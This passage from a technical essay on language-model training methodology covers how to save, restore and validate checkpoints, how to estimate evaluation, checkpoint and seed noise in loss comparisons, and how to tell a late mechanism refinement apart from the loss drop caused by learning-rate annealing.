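A study can lose this advantage by analysing only some of the saved checkpoints. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, at step 1,000 and each doubling up to 64,000, then at 143,000. The last gap covers more than half of training. Xun tested whether pushing a model's internal state along a direction that encodes the answer improved the answer more than pushing it in random directions. Only one of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, showed a clear improvement, with a score 2.49 standard deviations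 above the random pushes.

Xun says that the checkpoint grid is too coarse to show whether this is a transient event. The neighbouring checkpoints in the study are at steps 4,000 and 16,000, so a real effect could have lasted anywhere from a moment to almost 12,000 steps. The result could also be chance, since about one in 48 normally distributed scores would be above 2. Ten more released checkpoints lie between steps 4,000 and 16,000, so anyone could check this without training a new model.

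For a developer, storage is the obstacle to saving closely spaced checkpoints. Wang, Tang and Qi report that the released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model take up 311 gigabytes, or about 2 gigabytes each. Saving the 16-bit weights alone every 67 steps would produce about 2,100 files totalling 4.3 terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume is typically about six times as large, because it also contains full-precision weights and the optimiser's state.

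### Saving when a cheap signal moves

A developer can run a small test very often and save extra checkpoints when its result changes, instead of saving densely throughout training. A test of 300 prompts with 20 tokens each processes 6,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 million in a Pythia batch, and needs only a forward pass. Running it at every step would add about 0.1% to the compute used for training.

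But the change begins before the signal moves, so the training system has to keep its most recent checkpoints in temporary storage and save them permanently once the signal moves. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying that someone carried out a claimed training run, also stores checkpoints temporarily. It divides the run into short segments and saves a checkpoint at the start of each. After each pass through the data, it keeps a random sample of segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one pass's worth of checkpoints plus the sample.

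Testing every 50 steps gives 2,860 results over a Pythia run. If the noise in these results is normally distributed and independent, about eight will fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. A threshold of three standard deviations is therefore acceptable when a false alarm adds only a few files.

A trigger detects only changes that affect the signal it monitors. During the name-completion dip, a trigger based on name-completion accuracy would have fired, but one based on general-text loss would not. Triggered checkpoints are also an unrepresentative sample of the run, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often changes happen and still need checkpoints at regular intervals.

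### Restarting from a checkpoint

If the run is already over, a researcher may still be able to get finer checkpoints by rerunning part of it. Suppose the invented refinement persisted, and the token group's loss differs between steps 80,000 and 81,000. She can restart from step 80,000 and save every 50 steps, which divides that interval into twenty. In a run as long as Pythia's, this repeats 0.7% of the training.

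Restarting is much less useful for a transient event that fell between checkpoints, because nothing indicates which interval to repeat. She could repeat a random sample. Repeating thirty of Pythia's 143 intervals would take about a fifth of the original training compute. If she found no event in the thirty, she could be 95% confident that at most about 9% of all intervals contain one.

The restart has to recreate more than the weights. Optimisers such as Adam use running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update. If those averages restart from zero, the first updates will differ from the original ones, and the disturbance could look like an event. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-disease classifier trained in sessions with a time limit. Its resumable checkpoints held the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number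 generators, the exact place in the data, and a fingerprint of the configuration.

Two other faults can spoil a restart without causing an error message. First, software that converts checkpoints between formats can load the wrong weights or resume from the wrong state. *Plumbline* (2026), a set of checks for training software, tests the conversion by training for one step with the learning rate at zero, exporting the model, and checking that the weights are unchanged. Second, a processor can compute wrong numbers, which is called silent hardware corruption. According to *SCOUT* (2026), this can contaminate recent checkpoints before anyone notices, so SCOUT restarts training only from checkpoints confirmed by a repeated computation.

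After repeating the interval, the researcher should confirm that the training went the same way, and matching loss curves aren't enough to show this. *ZOCheck* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes, computes a hash of all the weights after every step. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice two sets of weights share one only if they are identical to the last bit. In its tests, the recovered run matched an uninterrupted one exactly.

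Where exact agreement is out of reach, *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated segment ends from the recorded one, relative to the distance that the weights travelled:

$$r=\frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{start}}\rVert},$$

with $\hat\theta_{\text{end}}$ the weights after the repeat. A value of 0.01 means that the repeat missed the original endpoint by 1% of the journey. This is reassuring about the segment as a whole, but a brief event in the middle could still differ.

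### Deterministic retraining

Researchers can also start without stored checkpoints and create them later. Truong (2026) did this in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* with small models learning to add numbers modulo 97.

1. Train the model once. Every 100 steps, record the loss, the accuracy, the overall size of the weights and a hash of the model, but save no checkpoint.

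2. Choose the interesting steps from this record, using a rule fixed in advance.

3. Train again from the same random seed and save checkpoints only at those steps. At each one, compare the hash, loss and weight size with the first run. If they don't match, stop.

The result is a checkpoint of the original run, not of a similar run like the dense Pythia rerun. This requires forcing the software to perform every calculation in the same order. Before taking measurements, Truong ran the same stretch of training twice from early, middle and late checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Equal accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same score.

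This method requires a second training run, or part of one if the first saved a few full checkpoints to restart from. Truong's models had a single layer and trained for 30,000 steps on one workstation. A large run is much harder to repeat exactly because it spreads its calculations over many processors and may change hardware along the way. Even then, comparing the hashes shows by which recorded step the second run has diverged from the first.

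Truong's main experiment hints at how long an inexact repeat remains a fair substitute. It continued each of 114 checkpoints three times on different random batches, each time with and without a brief increase in weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The starting checkpoint accounted for 93% of the relevant variance in the response to this disturbance after 500 steps, 59% after 1,000, and 53% after 2,000. So in this small model, the choice of batches mattered a good deal within 1,000 steps. A researcher who restarts a run but can't recover the original data order should be cautious about events late in the repeated segment.

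### Faulty checkpoint files

A bad checkpoint file can hide a real change or make it look as if one happened when it didn't. If the same weights appear under two step numbers, the model will seem not to have changed between them. If a file contains weights from somewhere else, the difference will look like a transient event.

The public checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 116,000 is a case of the latter. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) paired the model's internal activity from step 47,000 with the readout from later steps. The readout is the final matrix that turns internal activity into scores for the next token. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with that from step 116,000 and 2.95 with that from step 130,000. This looks like a large late change that then reversed. The 160-million-parameter model showed nothing similar.

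Wang, Tang and Qi traced the problem to the checkpoint file for step 116,000, the only one for that model that came through a different release process. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, while those at step 116,000 appear to belong to another run. The error dates from the first upload, and they say that users of the file can't repair it. They left out every measurement that used it. Because their method looks back over five checkpoints, this removed six consecutive starting points, as well as those from which the method looked ahead to step 116,000.

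A few checks would catch most such errors. Xun required every checkpoint to have a different hash, which exposed a corrupted set of files for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Comparing hashes catches duplicates but not a file from another run, which the researcher can look for by comparing distances between weights. If a checkpoint is far from both of its neighbours while they are close to each other, she should suspect a bad file before a real change in the model. She can also compare the loss she measures with the training log for the same step. A large disagreement suggests a bad file, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because a complete model from another run could have a similar loss.

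## Measuring the noise floor of a loss comparison

Suppose a researcher measures held-out loss at two checkpoints and finds it 0.003 nats lower at the later one. To interpret that difference, she needs to know the noise floor, which has three sources. Evaluation noise comes from testing on a limited sample of text, checkpoint noise comes from the random movement of the weights, and seed variation is the difference between runs that differ only in initialisation or data order.

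Which of these matters depends on what she claims. If she claims only that one saved model predicts this kind of text better than another, she only has to rule out evaluation noise, and even that disappears if she restricts the claim to the exact text she tested. If she claims that the model improved between two stages of training, she also has to rule out checkpoint noise, because she may have happened to save a good checkpoint. If she claims that models trained this way generally go through the refinement, she needs several runs.

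Most claims about a late refinement compare two stages of one run, so checkpoint noise usually decides whether they hold up.

### Standard errors and correlated tokens

Losses on single tokens vary widely. A model may lose almost nothing on the second half of a common word and 8 nats on a surname. If the per-token losses have a standard deviation of $s$ and the $N$ tokens are independent, the standard error of their mean is

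$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In a hypothetical case where per-token loss has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the mean loss over one million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0025 nats. If the researcher tests each of two checkpoints on its own million tokens, their variances add, and the difference in mean loss has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.0025$, or about 0.0035 nats. The refinement in the invented run lowers the mean loss by 0.0005 nats, about a seventh of the standard error of the difference.

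Real tokens are not independent. A document on an unfamiliar subject, or in an unusual style, is harder to predict from beginning to end. If each document contributes $m$ tokens and the losses of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Even a tiny correlation within documents matters when the documents are long. With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error is 3.3 times what it would be if all the tokens were independent. The million tokens are then equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones. Taking 100 tokens from each of 10,000 documents would reduce the factor to 1.4. The researcher can still give the model each full document as context and score only 100 positions in it.

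In practice she doesn't need to estimate $\rho$. If $d_i$ is the quantity she is averaging at token $i$ and $\bar d$ is its mean, she can add up the deviations within each document before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{documents } j}\Big(\sum_{i\in j}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

When tokens in a document tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error rises. The formula needs at least several dozen documents, however many tokens they contain.

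### The gain from a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the researcher tests both checkpoints on the same text and subtracts the losses token by token. A surname that costs one checkpoint 8 nats will cost the other about 8 nats as well, so most of the variation between tokens cancels. If the losses at the two checkpoints have the same spread $s$ and a correlation of $c$ across tokens, the spread of the differences is

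$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

If the differences have a spread of 0.3 nats, which implies a correlation of 0.993 when $s=2.5$, the standard error of the mean difference over a million independent tokens is 0.0003 nats. Without pairing, the standard error is 0.0035 nats, and reaching 0.0003 nats would take about 139 times as much text.

Pairing helps less as the checkpoints get further apart. In the models discussed earlier, the typical token's loss moved by half a nat over a doubling of training, so the spread of the paired differences must be at least about 0.5 nats. The assumed 0.3 is plausible only for checkpoints closer together. Tokens in the same document may also improve together, so the correction for documents applies to paired differences too. If the differences also had a within-document correlation of 0.01, the error in the example with 1,000 documents would rise from 0.0003 to 0.001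 nats.

A training log can't provide a paired comparison because every step uses new text. With a per-token standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the average loss over a Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens has a standard error of at least 0.0017 nats from the choice of text alone.

### Noise that more text cannot remove

A model's loss curve would jitter even if each checkpoint were tested on unlimited text. Each update follows the gradient from one random batch, so the weights constantly overshoot in some directions and drift in others, which changes the loss.

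Call the standard deviation of this jitter $\tau$. If the jitter at the two checkpoints is independent, the total error of a paired comparison is

$$\sqrt{2\tau^2+\frac{s_d^2}{N}}.$$

More text shrinks only the second term. With an assumed checkpoint noise of 0.002 nats, the error settles at 0.0028:

| Independent tokens | Unpaired, evaluation noise only | Paired, evaluation noise only | Paired, with checkpoint noise |
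|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0041 |
| 1 million | 0.0035 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 |
| 100 million | 0.00035 | 0.00003 | 0.0028 |

Evaluating on 100 million tokens instead of one million barely improves the comparison and can mislead. With 100 million tokens, a difference of 0.003 nats is 100 times the paired evaluation noise, so a researcher who reported only that error would seem to have overwhelming evidence. But two checkpoints with this much checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise differ by at least 0.003 nats about 29% of the time.

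Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found the same limit with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks, and for some, results improved little beyond about 1,000 questions. The largest benchmark, with about 30,000 machine-generated questions, had the most checkpoint noise, more than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. A large test set therefore doesn't guarantee low noise, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the benchmarks also differ in content.

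### Measured checkpoint noise

Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores $m_i$ over its last $n$ checkpoints, divided by the mean score:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}.$$

Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. A researcher tracking a single loss can skip the division and keep the result in nats.

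Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points. Comparing the worst of these checkpoints with a later, better one could therefore show a gain of up to 1.7 points. The range overstates the typical error and grows with the number of checkpoints. For 30 independent, normally distributed scores, the range averages about 4.1 standard deviations, which would put the noise in a single checkpoint's score near 0.4 points.

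Loss is usually less noisy than accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, so a tiny shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while the loss changes only slightly. Heineman and colleagues compared the two using a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the spread of scores between models trained on different data by the checkpoint noise. For 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, the ratio was 6.6 for accuracy and 44.8 for a loss computed on the correct answers.

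These are benchmark results, and the loss on ordinary held-out text may behave differently. The 0.002 nats in the table is an assumption that a researcher should replace with a measurement from her own run.

### How many checkpoints a noise estimate needs

An estimate of noise is itself noisy. Heineman and colleagues calculate that nine checkpoints are the minimum for the estimated standard deviation $s_n$ to fall within one true standard deviation $\sigma$ of the truth with 95% probability. For independent, normally distributed scores, $(n-1)s_n^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which turns the requirement into

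$$P\big(\chi^2_{n-1}<4(n-1)\big)>0.95.$$

But two checkpoints already meet this condition, with a probability of 0.954. The condition is very weak, since it accepts any estimate between zero and twice the true value. Nine is the correct answer if the tolerance is half a standard deviation, since the probability is then 0.960 with nine checkpoints and just under 0.95 with eight. So nine may be a sensible minimum, but the printed derivation doesn't support it.

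It is more useful to report an interval for the true noise. The same chi-square distribution gives these 95% intervals:

| Checkpoints | True noise, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 9 | 0.68 to 1.92 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 |

If nine checkpoints give a noise estimate of 0.002 nats, the true noise could be anywhere from 0.0014 to 0.0038 nats. A difference three times the estimate might then be only one and a half times the true noise.

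The intervals assume normally distributed scores, so a single outlying checkpoint can make them inaccurate. Heineman and colleagues tested their rule by drawing random subsets of the last 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On nearly every benchmark, five checkpoints always gave an estimate within the one-standard-deviation tolerance. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they did so in only 83% of draws. One score far from the other 29 would produce this result, because five random checkpoints would include it a sixth of the time, and the estimate would then be about 2.4 times the figure from all 30. Researchers should therefore plot the scores before computing their spread, and find out whether any outlier comes from a bad file, a failed evaluation or a loss spike.

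### Removing the trend

The standard deviation of the loss across checkpoints includes steady improvement as well as noise. At step 100,000 of the fit described earlier, the loss falls by about 0.0009 nats every 1,000 steps. Thirty checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart on a straight line with that slope have a standard deviation of 0.0079 nats, even though they contain no noise. That is four times the checkpoint noise in the invented case, so a researcher who used it as the noise floor would dismiss effects she could have detected.

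To avoid this, she can fit a straight line to the losses and measure the spread of what remains:

$$\hat\tau=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_i-\hat a-\hat b\,t_i\big)^2}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss at step $t_i$, and the divisor is $n-2$ because the line has two fitted parameters. The result still includes the evaluation noise that remains between checkpoints tested on the same text. She can remove this noise by subtracting its square from the square of the result, or make it negligible by using plenty of text.

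A researcher should fit the line to a stretch of training that excludes the suspected refinement, because including it would inflate the noise estimate. A very flexible curve can make the estimate too small by fitting the random jitter.

Comparing two runs at the same steps also removes much of the trend. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) studied whether 500 steps on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, help a model learn from ordinary text afterwards. One of its tests measures the average loss on passages that contain the same list of nouns twice, using six checkpoints of each run from step 5,000 to step 10,000. For twelve ordinary runs, the standard deviation across those checkpoints was between 0.041 and 0.093 nats. When each ordinary run's loss was subtracted from that of a matching run with bracket training,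 the standard deviation of the differences was lower in ten of the twelve cases, and as low as 0.021. If the losses of the two runs had varied independently, subtraction would have increased the standard deviation, so the runs must have shared much of their movement.

### Correlated checkpoints

If the loss is slightly above its trend at one step, it will probably still be above it ten steps later, because the weights have hardly changed. Checkpoints this close together therefore provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

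Let $r$ be the correlation between the deviations of neighbouring checkpoints from the trend. If the correlation fades geometrically, to $r^2$ at two checkpoints' distance, $r^3$ at three and so on, then for the purpose of averaging, a long series of $n$ checkpoints is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. Thirty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.5 count for ten, and with a correlation of 0.8 they count for about three. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't get around this, because $r$ rises as they move closer together.

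The correlation also affects noise estimates. Checkpoints from a short stretch of training can all lie above the trend, and their spread around their own mean will then underestimate the noise. The chi-square intervals above don't account for this.

For two neighbouring checkpoints, however, correlation makes the comparison more precise. The checkpoint noise of their difference is $\tau\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, so with a correlation of 0.5 the floor in the invented case drops from 0.0028 to 0.002 nats. The researcher can estimate this noise directly from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints in a quiet stretch of the run, after subtracting their mean. She should use the same spacing as in her planned comparison.

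### Matching the learning rate

The learning rate scales every update, including its random part. In a simple model with one weight, a bowl-shaped loss and random errors in the gradient, the jitter in the loss is proportional to the learning rate for small learning rates. If the rate falls to a tenth of its peak and stays there, the jitter eventually falls to a tenth as well. A lower rate also makes the weight respond more slowly, so its deviations last more steps and neighbouring checkpoints become more alike. Real networks are more complicated, but there is good reason to expect both effects in them.

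A researcher should therefore estimate the noise at the learning rate used at the training step her claim is about. Heineman and colleagues use the last checkpoints of a run, which are convenient for comparing finished models. If the learning rate has decayed by then, these checkpoints will understate the noise in the middle of training. For a claim about step 80,000 of a run with a long stable phase, she should use stable-phase checkpoints near that step.

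If the two checkpoints she compares have different learning rates, their noise levels differ too, and she should replace $2\tau^2$ with $\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2$. This corrects the estimated size of the error but doesn't account for the drop in average loss that annealing causes.

### Averaging over checkpoints

Since a single checkpoint's loss can be low by chance, the researcher can average the losses of several checkpoints before the suspected change and several after it. Averaging the weights instead would create a new model and partly imitate annealing. With $k$ independent checkpoints on each side, checkpoint noise contributes an error of $\tau\sqrt{2/k}$ to the difference between the two averages.

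Yamaguchi and colleagues show how much a result can depend on which checkpoint is measured. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For one 500-million-parameter model, bracket training seemed to raise accuracy by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and accuracy was higher with bracket training at only two of the six.

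The standard deviation across those six checkpoints was 2.02 points, so the average has a standard error of 0.82 if the checkpoints are independent. The run therefore shows no clear effect, rather than showing that bracket training does harm. The last checkpoint also came at the end of annealing, while most of the others came before annealing, so some of the discrepancy might reflect the learning rate. But other models had the same problem. In six of twelve comparisons, the BLiMP result at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average across checkpoints. The average score over ten other benchmarks did not change sign in any of the twelve.

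Averaging helps only modestly when checkpoint noise isn't the main problem. Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models rank pairs of training datasets in the same order as larger models. Averaging the last five checkpoints instead of using the last one alone raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the combined score on 30 benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, most changes were under one point, and some were negative.

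For the invented run, averaging is not enough. Reducing the error to 0.0005 nats, the size of the signal, takes 32 independent checkpoints on each side. At a spacing of 1,000 steps, these cover 64,000 steps, over which the loss ordinarily declines by far more than 0.0005 nats. The researcher would have to fit the slope and the sudden drop together, which roughly doubles the error because a gradual decline and a drop in the middle look similar. Averaging also weakens transient events. An event that affects only one of five checkpoints appears in their average at a fifth of its size.

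The loss on the affected token group is again a far better measurement than the average loss. Its checkpoint noise is probably larger, because random improvements in one group no longer offset random declines in another. But even if that noise were 0.05 nats, similar to the spreads that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured on their noun lists, the difference between two checkpoints would have an error of 0.07 nats, well below the group's signal of 0.5 nats.

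### Seed variation

Evidence from one run, however precise, can't show what other runs would do. In the noun-list test, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran one comparison with three random seeds at 3 billion parameters. With the first seed, bracket training changed the loss by −0.073 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.024 across the six checkpoints. Treating the checkpoints as independent gives a standard error of about 0.01, so the improvement looks very clear. The other two seeds gave +0.014 and −0.040. The average over all three is −0.033 with a standard error of 0.025, which is compatible with no effect.

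Three runs also give a poor estimate of seed variation. By the chi-square calculation, the true spread could be anywhere from half to about six times the measured one.

Inferring seed variation from checkpoint noise would take less compute. Heineman and colleagues tested this by training twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. To separate seed variation from checkpoint noise, they averaged each run's scores over its final checkpoints before comparing runs. Across benchmarks, the noise over a run's final checkpoints predicted the variation from initialisation with an $R^2$ of 0.82, the variation from data order with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise over the whole run with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

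Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tend to have more seed variation. This correlation helps in choosing a benchmark, but it doesn't show how large one is relative to the other. If seed variation were exactly three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, the $R^2$ would be 1, but a researcher who used checkpoint noise as her estimate of seed variation would understate her error by a factor of three.

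For small models, researchers can measure the noise floor directly using public sets of repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest such set for Pythia, adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the original runs. Initialisation and data order change together between these runs, so researchers can't use them to determine how much each contributes to the noise.

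Average benchmark scores were largely consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the 410-million-parameter model that had loss spikes. Individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa reached about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there. If a model's answers were spread evenly over four options, two runs would give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Runs with nearly the same average score can therefore differ widely in which questions they get right, and a refinement that affects a small token group may vary between seeds far more than the average loss does.

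Timing also varies between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each run into five phases based on properties of its weights, such as their overall size. The last phase began at about step 100,000 in the 160-million-parameter runs, with a variation of 1,600 steps between seeds, and at about step 114,000 in the 410-million-parameter runs, with a variation of 4,900. Mechanism refinements are distinct from these phases, but if their timing varies as much, comparing all runs at the same two steps could catch some runs before the change and others after it. It would be better to search for the change within a window in each run, and to repeat the search on stretches where nobody expects a change to see how often it finds one by chance.

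For each run, the researcher should then compute the change in loss from before to after and measure how much that change varies between runs. The subtraction cancels any difference in the overall level of loss between runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark scores show the benefit of this pairing. The average score of their ordinary 3-billion-parameter runs varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain from bracket training, computed within each seed, was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

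## Separating a refinement from the loss drop of learning-rate annealing

The loss usually drops sharply when annealing begins, and this drop can hide a late refinement or be mistaken for one. A lower learning rate reduces the random movement of the weights, so the loss falls even if the model's mechanisms stay the same.

Take the one-weight model from the previous section, with a loss of $\lambda x^2/2$ and random gradient errors of variance $\sigma^2$. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, derive its long-run average loss at a constant learning rate $\eta$:

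$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4} \quad\text{for small } \eta\lambda.$$

Lowering the rate reduces this loss, although the bottom of the bowl hasn't moved and the weight has learned nothing new.

### The river-valley model

A real network also keeps improving while it is being jostled. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) accounts for both effects by comparing the loss surface to a valley with steep walls and a river running gently downhill along its floor. In this picture, movement along the river is lasting progress, while bouncing between the walls temporarily raises the loss. A high learning rate moves the model quickly downstream but makes it bounce high up the walls. Annealing lets it settle close to the river, so the loss drops to reflect progress the model had already made.

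For a constant learning rate, their result is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_k)] \approx L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $w_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps and $d$ is the number of weights. The term $L_{\text{river}}(\eta k)$ is the loss on the river itself, which depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The other term is the bouncing cost. During annealing, the current learning rate replaces $\eta$ in the bouncing cost, and progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far.

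The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a small learning rate, a straight river, and walls much steeper than the riverbed. It also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction across the river and absent along it. Language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover. The constant also looks too large for the stable phase, since the one-weight formula gives $\eta\sigma^2/4$ per direction for the same noise. But the argument here only requires the extra loss from bouncing to be proportional to the learning rate, which is true in both formulas.

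Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens, then annealed a second branch for 5 billion tokens from the 20-billion-token checkpoint. When they mixed the weights of the constant-rate checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions, the loss was lower in between than at either end, as if the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of the valley. When they mixed the weights from the start and end of annealing, the loss fell smoothly towards the annealed end. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same two patterns in a 160-million-parameter language model and a small image classifier, so the valley isn't unique to language models.

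The drop may have a simpler explanation. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reproduced its shape without assuming a river, using a general error bound for convex functions, which have no separate valleys. The bound shows a sudden drop only if the gradients don't shrink to zero during training. For example, the V-shaped loss $|x|$ has a slope of the same size everywhere, so a weight near the bottom keeps jumping across it by a distance $\eta$, and only a lower learning rate brings it closer. In both accounts, the loss can drop suddenly without the model forming a new mechanism.

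### Comparing the drop with a refinement

Suppose bouncing adds 0.06 nats to the loss in the invented run, and the developer lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over ten checkpoint intervals. If the added loss shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, the loss falls by 0.006 nats per interval, twelve times the refinement's 0.0005-nat signal. To see the refinement in the average loss, the researcher would have to predict the annealing drop over the same interval to within about 8%.

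The affected token group still has a signal of 0.5 nats, far larger than the whole annealing drop. But she can't assume that annealing lowers the loss equally on every token. Wen and colleagues argue that the steep walls come from tokens that are hard to predict even in principle. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the curvature of the loss for a city, summed over its weights, equals $1-\sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. The curvature is 0.095 for a city where 95% of residents have one name and the other 5% share another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names.

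They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about these cities, once at a constant learning rate and once with annealing. Annealing helped more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. For the predictable cities, the loss was slightly higher with annealing than at a constant rate. A token group such as easy verb agreements might therefore gain less from annealing than the average token, or get worse.

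### Experiments on the shape of annealing

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, studied annealing by itself. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps and started every standard annealing run from that checkpoint. Each run lasted another 6,600 steps and ended at a learning rate of zero, but some kept the rate high until late while others lowered it quickly at the start.

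The perplexity on held-out text, which is $e$ raised to the loss, closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve, as we would expect if most of the drop came from reduced bouncing. This also suggests testing a suspected refinement by comparing the learning-rate curves $1-\sqrt{x}$ and $1-x^2$, where $x$ is the completed fraction of annealing. Halfway through, the learning rate is at 29% of its peak on the first curve and 75% on the second. If bouncing adds 0.06 nats to the loss before annealing, annealing would by then have removed about 0.042 nats on the first curve and 0.015 on the second.

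A drop caused by the falling rate should therefore come earlier on the square-root curve. If the river-valley model is right, a refinement that depends on progress along the river should come earlier on the square curve, because the sum of that curve's learning rates is always larger. The test can't distinguish reduced bouncing from a refinement caused by the low rate itself, because both would come earlier on the square-root curve.

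Dremov and colleagues also trained models with nine different data orders for each curve. They split the gap between these models $m_i$ and a better reference model $m^*$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)]-L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\mathbb{E}_i[m_i])-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)]-L(\mathbb{E}_i[m_i])}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_i[m_i]$ is the model made by averaging the weights of all nine. The reference is a similar average of models that annealed for 33,000 steps on repeated passes over the same data. The variance is the loss that averaging removes, so it measures how far up the walls the individual models are scattered. The bias is the loss that remains, which more training can reduce.

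Annealing curves that kept the learning rate high for longer tended to leave more variance and less bias, while curves that lowered it quickly tended to do the opposite. The best final losses came from curves in between. So the shape of the curve affects how much further the model improves during annealing, in addition to any earlier progress that annealing reveals.

None of this shows whether mechanisms change during annealing. Every 1,000 steps, Dremov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple readouts that predict the next token from a single layer's activity. The probes' predictions improved during annealing, and those from the final layers improved most relative to where they had started. But the researchers say that they reached no useful conclusions from this and that it remains unclear which mechanisms change. Either less noise in the weights or a real refinement could improve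 a probe's predictions.

Annealing may do more than remove noise. Belloni and colleagues found that the loss surface became more sharply curved as the learning rate fell. They suggest that smaller steps let the model follow steep, narrow directions that were inaccessible at the higher rate. A refinement that requires moving in those directions might therefore appear only during annealing.

### Noise that doesn't scale with the learning rate

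Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) show in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* that the linear rule depends on the kind of noise and the optimiser. They write the variance of the gradient noise as $\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, where the first term is constant and the second vanishes as the gradient $\nabla f$ shrinks to zero.

If $\sigma_0$ is zero, plain SGD on a bowl-shaped loss needs no annealing, because its steps and their errors shrink together as it nears the bottom. An optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient always takes steps of length $\eta$, so it retains an average loss proportional to $\eta^2$. AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, showed the same $\eta^2$ pattern in the simulations. If $\sigma_0$ is above zero, a constant learning rate leaves some loss remaining for every optimiser studied, and for SGD that loss is roughly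 proportional to $\eta$.

They also trained a small network on 1,500 images of handwritten digits. Its gradient noise mostly disappeared as the gradient shrank. Annealing over 95% of the run helped only the sign-based optimiser, and made the final training loss 2.4 times worse for SGD and 3.5 times worse for Adam. Adam didn't follow the $\eta^2$ prediction because the gradient shrank faster than Adam's running averages could adjust, so its steps became smaller without any change in the learning rate.

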